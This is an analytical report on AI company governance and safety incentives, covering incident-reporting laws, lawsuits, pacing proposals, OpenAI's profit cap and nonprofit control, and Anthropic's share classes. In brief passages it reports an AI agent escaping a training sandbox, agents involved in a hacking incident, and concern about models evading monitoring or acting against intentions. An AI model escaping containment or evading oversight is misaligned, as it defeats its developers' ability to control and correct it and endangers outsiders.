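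Developers had almost no duty to report incidents in 2019. California now requires large developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, and to alert the authorities within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The narrow definition includes losing control of a model if this injures someone, but probably not a chatbot giving one person fatal medical advice. A similar law in New York, due to take effect in January 2027, shortens the 15-day deadline to 72 hours.

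The European Union's AI Act defines incidents more broadly. Developers of the most capable models must report deaths and serious harm to health, among other things. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, though it still has to obey the Act.

Neither California nor the EU gives researchers a public database like the one Kim used. California plans to publish only an anonymized yearly summary, starting in 2027. Volunteers and nonprofits keep lists of AI incidents drawn largely from press reports, so a widely used chatbot will appear more often even if it is no more dangerous.

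AI developers can see far more than outsiders can. A drug maker has to wait for a doctor or patient to report a problem, while a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can search the conversations. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. Outsiders could not have produced that estimate and can't easily check it.

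They also rely on developers to tell them what happens before a release. When eight American states sued OpenAI in October 2026, they cited the company's admissions about a hacking incident that involved its AI agents and Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, has published a brief independent investigation of how the agents behaved. But no agency has a general power to investigate such incidents the way the NTSB investigated Uber's crash.

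Outsiders can test a public chatbot more easily than a drug, because anyone can type questions into it. Thousands of users will find a common fault within days, but they are much less likely to find a rare one, or a fault in a model that the developer uses only internally.

Ownership probably matters more when outsiders can't easily see a developer's faults. Scrutiny by journalists and regulators seems to have helped make listed companies' workplaces safer. But outsiders can't put much pressure on a developer over faults they can't see, so how careful it is depends more on what its owners and managers want.

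### Who pays for the harm

Askell and colleagues doubted that liability would make AI developers careful. They worried about harm to outsiders, harm too large for a company to pay for, and harm spread so widely that nobody can blame one company, as when people lose trust in what they read online.

Lawsuits have become much more common since then. OpenAI faces dozens of private suits, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). In June 2026, Florida became the first American state to sue it. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October.

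Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling ChatGPT safe when it was harmful. The alleged harms include dangerous medical advice, encouragement of delusions, and help with suicide and violence. The states also say that OpenAI hurried from one release to the next without enough testing, despite whistleblowers' warnings. Iowa makes a separate claim about how the company tests autonomous agents.

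The states also make ownership part of their case. According to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026), they describe a "reckless pursuit of profit" and argue that OpenAI's nonprofit status, which they consider largely abandoned, helped create a false appearance of safety. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and will keep adding safeguards.

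Even if the states win, the penalties may be small for a company of OpenAI's size. The same legal approach won $942 million from Meta, an amount OpenAI would spend in about two days at the average rate implied by the computing commitments Altman described in 2025. A developer could also avoid some deception claims by promising less instead of testing more.

Private injury lawsuits give developers a more direct reason to test their products. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product liability claims against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over her son's suicide. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt rules that treat software, including AI, as a product. People injured by defective software will then be able to claim compensation without proving the developer was negligent, but they will still have to show that the defect caused the injury.

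Liability is therefore stronger than it was in 2019, but it works better for injured users than for people harmed by someone else's use of AI. A patient whose hospital loses its records in a cyberattack may never learn that the attackers used AI, let alone whose model it was.

When liability is weak, an owner's patience does less to protect the public, so the owner's concern for strangers matters more. The studies of earnings targets are mostly about impatience, so they are a poor guide to the harm that AI might do to people other than its users.

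### No general approval before release

A drug company can't sell a new medicine in the United States until the FDA has reviewed its trials. American car makers certify their own cars, but the cars must meet detailed federal safety standards. An impatient owner in either industry can cut spending, but the company must still meet these requirements.

American developers of AI models have no comparable minimum. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report with each new frontier model, and it can fine them up to $1 million per violation. But the developer decides which risks are acceptable and doesn't need anyone's approval to release the model.

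The EU comes closer to setting a minimum. Developers of the most capable models must test them and reduce serious risks, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them and restrict or recall a model. But the Commission does not approve models before they go on sale. China requires providers of public chatbots to pass a security assessment and register before launch, but much of the assessment concerns politically forbidden content, so it does not seem equivalent to a drug trial.

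Some developers have asked for stricter rules. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for testing before release in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. In November 2026 he proposed five principles for legislation, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists:

- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- outside evaluators who work inside the company with access like an employee's
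- a speed limit on using AI to improve AI
- a slower pace of progress at the frontier

In April, OpenAI made suggestions about auditing and incident reporting. According to Fortune (2026), Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI called them an improvement but pointed out that OpenAI executives were also involved in Leading the Future, a political group that lobbies for industry-friendly policies. The people who control a developer can therefore affect safety by influencing the rules that apply to everyone, an effect that studies of recalls don't measure.

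Ownership probably matters more in AI because developers have no minimum standard to meet. In coal mining, weaker enforcement seems to have widened the safety gap between mines with listed and private owners. The gap could be wider still in AI, which has hardly any inspections.

### Withdrawing a model

A developer can replace a model on its own servers overnight, which makes releasing early less risky. In the earlier example, the patient owner waited because a 2% chance of losing $4 billion, an expected loss of $80 million, outweighed the $50 million cost of delay. If the company could withdraw the product quickly enough to limit the loss to $1 billion, the expected loss would fall to $20 million, and the same owner would release early.

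Releasing a model and withdrawing it if problems appear may be sensible when the likely fault is a rude or wrong answer. But withdrawing a model can't bring back someone who followed its advice and died, or recover data that an agent has stolen. It can also be commercially awkward. When OpenAI removed its GPT-4o model in August 2025, users complained so loudly that it restored the model for paying customers within days.

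When a hosted model's faults are small and reversible, ownership may matter less before release, because both patient and impatient owners have reason to release the model and fix it later. Ownership matters more after release, when the company must decide whether to admit a fault. An AI developer can delay admitting one as easily as the device makers whose chief executives owned a lot of stock.

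A developer can't withdraw model weights once it has published them, and users can remove some of the safeguards by training the model further. If a dangerous ability is discovered a month later, even a patient or public-spirited owner can't correct the mistake. The owner's attitude therefore matters mainly when the developer is deciding whether to publish.

AI also differs from drugs and cars because a model can harm outsiders before its release. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it from other systems. Research on recalls covers only products that people can already buy, so it offers little guidance on whether owners influence how carefully a company runs its experiments.

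### Competition between developers

Askell and colleagues argued that race pressure could lead AI companies to spend less on safety than they would prefer, leaving them in roughly the same positions but with more dangerous products. The argument depends on there being a real advantage to being first. They acknowledged that companies that enter a market later sometimes do better, because they can learn from the first company's research and mistakes.

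Employees and leaders of AI developers now describe much the same problem. In July 2026, senior employees of several developers signed a statement that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. On 12 September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower progress in AI capabilities and warned of a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day.

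These four men run developers with very different owners. Their agreement suggests that competition affects all these companies, whether a nonprofit, a founder or a trust chooses the board. But it's weak evidence, because blaming rivals is convenient for any company that doesn't want to slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to list its shares when Amodei proposed slowing down. A leading company loses less than its rivals if they all slow down.

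OpenAI made a more specific proposal on 30 November. Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. They proposed measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of four means that predicting the next word is, on average, as uncertain as choosing between four equally likely words, so a lower score is better. Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman didn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that developers obeyed it, or what would happen to a developer that didn't.

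In its reply on 4 December, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic published its own figures on pretraining loss, which measures the same thing as perplexity on a different scale. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, was eager to work on shared measures but saw three problems with using this one as a limit.

The main problem is that the score covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which the model practises tasks and receives feedback. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of general ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the less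 capable model first.

Kaplan also thinks developers could make the loss look worse without making a model weaker. He thinks a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. He would also track a model's overall ability after training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) agree that developers could game the measure. They think a limit would be useful, but less useful than other ways of slowing progress.

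Askell and colleagues' work helps explain why such an agreement is hard to reach. They thought companies would cooperate more readily if they trusted one another and would lose little if a rival broke its promise. Under OpenAI's proposal, a developer that stopped at the limit could not be sure that its rivals had stopped too. If they hadn't, it could lose customers, staff and investors before it found out.

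An agreement to slow down might also be illegal. On 18 September, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as Musk's AI business is now known. They argue that the companies broke antitrust law by making such an agreement, and that customers would get worse products for their money as a result. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

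Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" to allow some conversations about safety. Altman replied that developers don't need to wait for one. Senator Josh Hawley has ruled out supporting an exemption, and President Trump has rejected calls for regulation. Askell and colleagues had anticipated part of the dispute, arguing that companies can agree to maintain a level of safety while still competing in research, and that competition doesn't serve the public well when much of the harm falls on outsiders. A court might still see an agreement to delay better products as an ordinary restriction of supply.

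Developers have slowed down a little on their own. OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one, and has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a much longer wait of 60 to 90 days.

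Anthropic had been a listed company for less than two weeks when it announced these steps, and its shares rose by about 8% in early trading. This is weak evidence against the idea that public investors punish any delay, because it covers only one morning's trading. Investors may also have thought the delay too short to matter, or hoped that the proposed law would slow Anthropic's rivals as well.

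Strong competition makes ownership matter less, because a careful owner who falls too far behind will lose customers and influence to a careless one. Ownership still matters when a developer has enough of a lead or enough cash to delay a release for a while. Antitrust law may even make ownership matter more, because if courts prevent developers from slowing down together and the government doesn't require them to, each company has to decide for itself whether to hold back.

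## OpenAI's profit cap and nonprofit control

OpenAI has used two safeguards against investor pressure. A profit cap limited how much money investors could receive, and nonprofit control gave final authority to a board that was not accountable to them. OpenAI dropped the cap in October 2025 but kept a form of nonprofit control, so it matters which safeguard could have made its releases more careful.

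### How the cap worked

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. By 2019 its leaders had decided that they needed billions of dollars for computing power, more than donors were likely to give. That March they set up a company, controlled by the nonprofit's board, that could take investors' money.

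The cap covered investors and employees, according to OpenAI (2019). Each negotiated a limit in advance, and any profit above it went to the nonprofit. Backers in the first round, including Khosla Ventures and a charitable foundation run by LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, could receive up to 100 times their investment. If a $10 million investment earned $1.5 billion, the investor would receive at most $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $500 million.

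OpenAI expected to agree lower profit caps with later investors. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019 but wasn't part of the first round (Fortune, 2019), so the well-known cap of 100 times the investment may never have applied to OpenAI's largest backer. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* notes that OpenAI negotiated caps with individual investors rather than setting one for the whole company. It also cites 2023 press reports, which OpenAI had not confirmed, that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025.

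### What the cap did to incentives

Suppose OpenAI could choose between a cautious plan that was sure to return 30 times investors' money and a reckless one with a 10% chance of returning 500 times their money and a 90% chance of returning nothing. The table shows the average payment for each dollar invested, excluding any ordinary shares the nonprofit might own.

| Who receives the money | Cautious plan | Reckless plan |
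|---|---|---|
| Investors without a cap | 30 | 50 |
| Investors with a cap of 100 | 30 | 10 |
| The nonprofit, if investors have a cap of 100 | 0 | 40 |

Without a cap, investors who cared only about their average return would choose the reckless plan. With a cap of 100, they would receive 100 from a win instead of 500, so they would choose the cautious plan. A cap can therefore make investors more careful when the choice is between a good result and a small chance of an enormous one.

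But the money above the cap goes to the nonprofit, which would receive nothing from the cautious plan and an average of 40 from the reckless one. The cap therefore moves the temptation to choose the reckless plan from the investors to the body that controls the company. It makes the company safer only if the nonprofit's directors care more about the mission than about the size of the nonprofit's endowment.

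The cap also did nothing to slow an ordinary release. If launching a model in June instead of September would raise an investor's eventual return from 20-fold to 21-fold, the investor would keep the whole gain. Most release decisions were probably of this kind. Someone who invested at OpenAI's October 2024 valuation of $157 billion would have reached a hundredfold return only once the company was worth about $15.7 trillion, even if it issued no more shares.

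Investors who were sure to reach the cap would no longer care about extra profit, but they would still want their money soon. At an interest rate of 10%, a payment of 100 is worth about 91 if it arrives a year late. A cap that rose by 20% a year would remove this reason to hurry, because investors would receive 120 after a year's wait. But as the cap rose, it would gradually stop discouraging recklessness. After seven years the cap would be about 358, the reckless plan would be worth about 36 to investors, and they would again prefer it to the sure 30.

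The cap also did not make OpenAI pay for harm to third parties. Until their returns reached the cap, investors gained as much as any other company's shareholders when other people bore the losses from a careless release.

Altman justified dropping the cap in May 2025 by writing that it had made sense when there might be "one dominant AGI effort", but not with many strong companies, according to Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*. He has a point, because competition holds down profits and a 500-fold return is plausible mainly for a company that far outperforms its rivals. But the cap evidently bothered investors, which suggests they thought it could limit their returns. Reuters had reported in 2024 that OpenAI's new valuation depended on removing it. Investors in the two latest funding rounds could also reportedly reclaim $26.6 billion if OpenAI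 did not shed its nonprofit control by certain deadlines.

### November 2023

The nonprofit controlled the company through its board. Under the 2019 rules, only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the company, and only directors without one could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the mission came first, even if they lost everything they had put in. The board could dismiss the chief executive and, because the nonprofit managed the company, could in principle forbid a release.

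In November 2023 the board had six members. Altman, Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, worked for OpenAI. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher. On 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company the same day. The four directors did not block a product or change how OpenAI tested its models.

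No shareholder had the votes to overrule the directors who dismissed Altman, yet he was back within five days, and Sutskever, McCauley and Toner lost their board seats. Microsoft, which had by then committed about $13 billion, had no seat on the board and heard about the dismissal only minutes before the public. Over the weekend it offered jobs to Altman and Brockman, and then to any colleagues who wanted to join them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, who regretted his vote, signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned.

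Microsoft's offer of jobs made the staff's threat to leave OpenAI credible. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power and had rights to use its technology, so the staff could have continued much of their work there. If the directors had refused to give way, they might have kept control of OpenAI but lost almost all its staff.

Employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back. The venture firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value earlier that year. His dismissal put the sale in doubt, but it went ahead after he returned. But many employees admired Altman or thought the board had explained itself badly, so it is impossible to know how many signed the letter calling for his return because of the sale.

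These events showed that legal control of a company gives a board little power if the staff can leave together. They are weaker evidence that investors will overturn a safety decision, because it is unclear whether the board had made one. OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. In its March 2024 summary of the findings, the company attributed the decision to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

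A board might also find it easier to delay a model than to dismiss a popular chief executive. A two-month delay wouldn't normally deprive employees of their leader or a share sale, and few of them would resign over it. But the directors would have to know about the release in advance.

### What witnesses said about releases

Musk, who gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years, sued it in 2024, alleging that it had abandoned its charitable purpose. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026, and several people involved in the 2023 dismissal testified.

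Toner testified that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). She presented this as part of a wider pattern of secrecy and resistance to oversight. The directors had the power to stop the launch of what became OpenAI's most important product, but they had no chance to discuss it beforehand.

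OpenAI's internal deployment safety board reviews new models before release. Mira Murati testified that, while she was chief technology officer, Altman told her the legal department had decided that a new model didn't need this review, Peters reports in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*. When asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she said no, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*.

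Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. The governance expert David Schizer testified that a nonprofit's board could not accept such conduct. However, Piedmont Exedra explains that Schizer gave this opinion on the assumption that Molo could prove his account.

An earlier release of GPT-4 in India had also worried OpenAI's board, and TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* describes it as one of the warning signs that led to Altman's dismissal. Microsoft had reportedly tried the model there in its Bing search engine before the companies' joint safety board had approved it.

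If this testimony is accurate, WilmerHale's distinction between trust and safety is hard to maintain. The directors couldn't judge whether a product was safe if they didn't trust what managers told them about it. OpenAI's outside directors were part-timers who relied for information on the chief executive they were supposed to supervise. Sutskever said he had been considering his concerns about Altman for about a year before the dismissal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. A board with its own staff and a right to see test results might have found a milder remedy than dismissal during that year.

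The witnesses had personal or commercial reasons to criticise OpenAI. Toner lost her board seat after the dispute, Murati now runs a rival AI company, and Musk's AI business, xAI, competes with OpenAI. OpenAI argued that Musk had sued mainly to hurt a competitor. Questioned by OpenAI's lawyers, Campbell, who had criticised the company's approach to safety, agreed that in her "speculative opinion" that approach was better than xAI's.

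On 18 May, the jury in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI found that he had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit origins (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). Musk had asked the court to undo OpenAI's 2025 restructuring and remove Altman and Brockman, so the dismissal left the new structure and its leaders in place.

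### The 2025 restructuring

OpenAI's first restructuring plan, published in December 2024, would have ended nonprofit control. A public benefit corporation would have run the business, while the nonprofit ran charitable programmes in fields such as health and education. Charities are supervised by the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI was registered, and California, where it had its headquarters. After discussions with them, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. It completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025.

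All the owners now hold ordinary shares with no profit cap. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake, worth about $130 billion at the time. Under the old structure, it had reportedly owned only about 2%, along with the right to all profit above the caps. The Foundation also received a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

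The Foundation's power over the company comes from a separate class of shares, called Class N, rather than from its 26% stake. According to the memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025), these shares give the Foundation the sole right to appoint the company's directors, and only the Foundation's board can decide to give them up. The nonprofit hospitals that became for-profit usually gave up this kind of control.

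Shareholders other than the Foundation can't appoint directors, but they can remove some of them. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) explains that this takes a two-thirds vote and that they can remove no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If the Foundation had voted its 26% against a removal in October 2025, the others would have needed about 90% of all the other shares, including Microsoft's, to pass it. The Foundation could then have chosen the replacements.

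Both attorneys general agreed not to object to the restructuring in return for a series of undertakings. Several of them directly concern releases:

- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation. It can demand changes to a model or halt its release, even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
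- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not be a director of the company. He can attend its board meetings and must receive the information its directors receive.
- The company must report publicly on its mission at least once a year, and its senior managers must be available to meet the California attorney general's office every quarter.

The rule on safety is stricter than the law for other public benefit corporations, whose directors balance their public purpose against shareholders' returns. In the example of a company that gained $50 million by releasing early and would pay for only a tenth of any harm, directors of another public benefit corporation might decide that shareholders' gains justified the risk. OpenAI's directors would have to ignore those gains, but only if they treated the decision as a safety question.

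The undertakings also give outsiders some power to enforce these rules. Delaware's attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit, in OpenAI's case "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). A court in San Francisco would settle any dispute over the California agreement, which OpenAI can't end on its own. Not For Private Gain thinks regular meetings and specific promises might lead to closer oversight than before, although the nonprofit now manages less of the business.

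### Critics and OpenAI's replies

Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the Foundation's control "illusory", arguing that the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the business, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). The nonprofit's board did try to impose its will when it dismissed Altman, but it failed, and the new powers would be just as hard to use if the staff again threatened to leave.

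Another objection is that the same people run the Foundation and the company it supervises. When the restructuring took effect, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. Transformer says the directors largely defer to Altman. Not For Private Gain argues that even conscientious directors probably could not keep their two roles apart, and that the Foundation's power to dismiss the company's directors means little if the same people sit on both boards.

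OpenAI replies that the overlap helps the mission and the business succeed together and avoids "fragmented governance". It promised that a second director would leave the company's board within a year, and California requires annual training for directors who serve on both. A shared board keeps directors from first hearing about a product on social media, but it also means that most of the people who can veto a launch have already helped to plan it. When the new structure began, Kolter was the only nonprofit director who did not also sit on the company's board.

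The committee's power may also be narrower than it sounds. OpenAI has not published the September 2024 document that sets out the committee's authority. The mission takes priority on "safety and security issues", but what counts as one isn't always clear. If managers want to launch in June and testers ask for three more months, the board could treat the dispute as a matter of safety or of commercial timing. Not For Private Gain also raises the concern that part-time directors can't supervise thousands of employees without full-time staff of their own.

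Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask OpenAI to delay a release until it had reduced the risks. He would not say whether the committee had ever done this, so outsiders can't tell whether it delays dangerous models or approves everything.

Another worry is that the Foundation's wealth depends on OpenAI's value. At OpenAI's October 2025 valuation, any decision that lowered the company's value by 1% would cost the Foundation about $1.3 billion. The directors must ignore such losses when they make safety decisions, but they also want money for the Foundation's charitable work. A charitable owner can press a company hard when its share price falls, as the Danish foundation that controls Novo Nordisk did in 2025.

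Not For Private Gain argues that the warrant adds to this problem by rewarding speed. The warrant probably rewards gambling more than speed, because its value depends on the share price at the end of 15 years, not on how early the price rises. A certain ninefold increase would leave the warrant worthless, while an even chance of an 18-fold increase or a total loss would give it a 50% chance of paying out, even though the average result for ordinary shares is the same. The stock options that Wowak and colleagues linked to more recalls reward gambling in a similar way.

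Taylor (2025), who chairs OpenAI's board, argues in *Built to benefit everyone* that the restructuring gives the nonprofit large resources before AGI arrives, whereas most of the money promised by the old structure would have come only after investors had reached their caps. The Foundation plans to spend $25 billion on health and on protecting society from the risks of AI. His argument is a good answer to people who think the nonprofit sold its rights too cheaply, but it doesn't address whether the Foundation will stop a profitable release.

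OpenAI's critics have also accused it of abandoning its founding principles, which it denied in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). The company still follows its Charter, in which it promises to stop competing with another careful developer that comes close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. This promise addresses race pressure more directly than any profit cap or veto. But it isn't part of the company's certificate of incorporation, so Not For Private Gain doesn't consider it legally binding.

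### The delayed flotation

The end of the cap made it easier for OpenAI to sell shares to the public. When it filed confidentially to go public in June 2026, OpenAI said that some plans would probably be easier as a private company. That is plausible for a costly delay to a model, because a private company can explain the delay in confidence to a few large investors. A listed company may have to explain it publicly, and its share price can fall the same day.

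By September, Altman had said that OpenAI would not list in 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI's Next Round*. The company looked for private money instead. *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026) reports that investors offered to value OpenAI at $1.2 trillion, but the company thought it was worth $1.5 trillion. On 4 November, Brockman said he believed OpenAI would be ready to go public in 2027. *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (Kitson, 2026) adds that the company wanted to complete a private round of about $30 billion before Anthropic's listing, partly in case OpenAI's own listing was delayed.

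By 1 December, OpenAI had cut its fundraising target to $20 billion or less, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and had secured only about $11 billion. A financial adviser described "lots of arm twisting" of existing investors, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026). OpenAI now expects to go public in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

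OpenAI therefore still faces investor pressure as a private company. It has to persuade a limited number of investors, by a certain date, to help pay its very large computing bills. The Foundation can appoint every director but can't supply that much cash. If the Foundation's committee delayed a release by three months while the company was still raising money, the delay could jeopardize far more in funding than in sales.

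A listing would bring in money and ease that problem, but new shares would shrink the Foundation's 26% stake and could weaken its position. If the stake fell to 15%, other shareholders would need about 78% of the remaining shares to remove a director, compared with 90% in October 2025. The Foundation would still choose the replacement unless it gave up that right, and it would have to give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to that.

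## Public benefit corporations and Anthropic's trust

OpenAI's directors must put safety before shareholders' profits because two attorneys general insisted on it when the company restructured. Anthropic relies instead on the ordinary law of public benefit corporations (PBCs) and on its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic but choose most of its directors.

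### What Delaware law asks of directors

Both companies are registered in Delaware. State law requires a PBC's directors to balance shareholders' returns against the public benefit named in the charter, and to consider the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's public benefit as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

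The law doesn't set how much weight directors must give each interest. A court will accept their decision if they were well informed, had no conflict of interest, and reached a result that a person of sound judgment could approve. Since 2020, the law has stated that owning shares in the company does not by itself create a conflict. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a failure to balance the interests doesn't count as bad faith, so directors are unlikely to have to pay damages for it.

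In the earlier example, waiting cost the company $30 million more than releasing early, but early release had an expected cost of $200 million to the public. The directors of a PBC could wait, and shareholders would have little chance of winning a lawsuit over the lost $30 million. But the directors could also study the risk, decide that the product's benefits justified it, and release early. Courts would probably accept either decision.

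Directors of ordinary companies have considerable freedom too. They can nearly always defend extra testing as a way to protect the company's reputation, and courts seldom second-guess them. Courts intervene mainly when directors openly put something else before shareholders. In 2010, a Delaware court struck down a takeover defence at Craigslist, the classified advertising site, because its founders had adopted it to protect the site's community-minded culture rather than shareholder value.

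PBC status matters most when someone offers to buy the company. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis uses Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter as an example. Musk's offer was so high that refusing it would have breached the directors' duty to shareholders, even if they had thought he was the wrong person to run Twitter. A PBC's directors could have weighed the public's interest against the price.

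Only shareholders can sue a PBC's directors for failing to balance the interests. People harmed by a PBC's products can sue for their injuries, as with any company, but can't enforce its public purpose. At a listed PBC, the shareholders who sue must together own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's IPO price of $83, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares, so many investment funds could bring a case. They would have trouble winning it, and a shareholder has little financial reason to demand more caution than the company wants.

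A PBC can also give up that status if its directors propose the change and holders of a majority of the shares approve it. Until 2020 the law required two-thirds, and a company's charter can still set a threshold higher than a majority.

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, which introduced the trust in 2023, gives much the same account of the law's limits. It explains that PBC status allows directors to consider the public but doesn't make them accountable to it, because shareholders can still elect, dismiss and sue them. The company expected AI to create unusually large externalities, and wanted some directors to answer to someone other than investors.

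### When investors lose patience with a mission

Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, was a certified B Corp when it went public in 2015. B Corp status is a private certification for companies that meet social and environmental standards, not a legal form. In 2017, investors complained that Etsy was spending too much and growing too slowly. The board replaced the chief executive, and the company cut more than a fifth of its jobs. To keep its certification, Etsy would have had to become a public benefit corporation, but it gave up the certification instead.

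The French food company Danone had gone further by writing social and environmental aims into its articles of association. More than 99% of shareholders' votes supported the change in June 2020. Nine months later, after two investment funds campaigned over the company's weak results, the board removed Emmanuel Faber, the chairman and chief executive who had championed the change. Danone kept its legal status as a company with a mission, and the mission stayed in its articles, but the status did not protect Faber, who had decided how to pursue that mission.

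In 2021, Veeva, which makes software for drug companies, became the first listed company to convert into a public benefit corporation, with about 99% of votes cast in favor. Its public purpose includes making its customers' industries more productive. Customers pay Veeva for the same thing, so the purpose did not conflict with profit, and investors gave up little by approving the conversion.

The three cases are only indirect evidence about how carefully AI developers release products, because none of the companies had to choose between a launch date and a safety test. The cases suggest that shareholders will readily support a mission when it costs them little, and that dismissing the chief executive can matter more than changing the charter. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, told Ortutay that Anthropic's real test will come if the public benefit becomes costly.

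People appointed to protect a mission can also harm it. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted a board of independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the occupied Palestinian territories. After several American states sold their Unilever investments in protest, Unilever sold the Israeli business to a local company that continued the sales. Fortune (2026) describes work by scholars who use the term "Ben & Jerry's risk" for the danger that a mission's guardians will hurt investors and also achieve the opposite of what they wanted.

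A trust that stopped an AI release might face a similar problem. If staff and customers left for a less careful rival, the developer would lose money and the public might be no safer. This is a reason to block releases sparingly, but it is a weaker reason against a delay of a few weeks than against a permanent ban.

### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic separates profit rights from voting rights more thoroughly than Alphabet or Meta do. The table draws on Anthropic's October filing and *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), which describes the final prospectus.

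| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share; together 49.9% of the general vote | Full |
| F | One share, held by a company that belongs to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| T | One share, held by the trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors; no general vote | None |
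| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |
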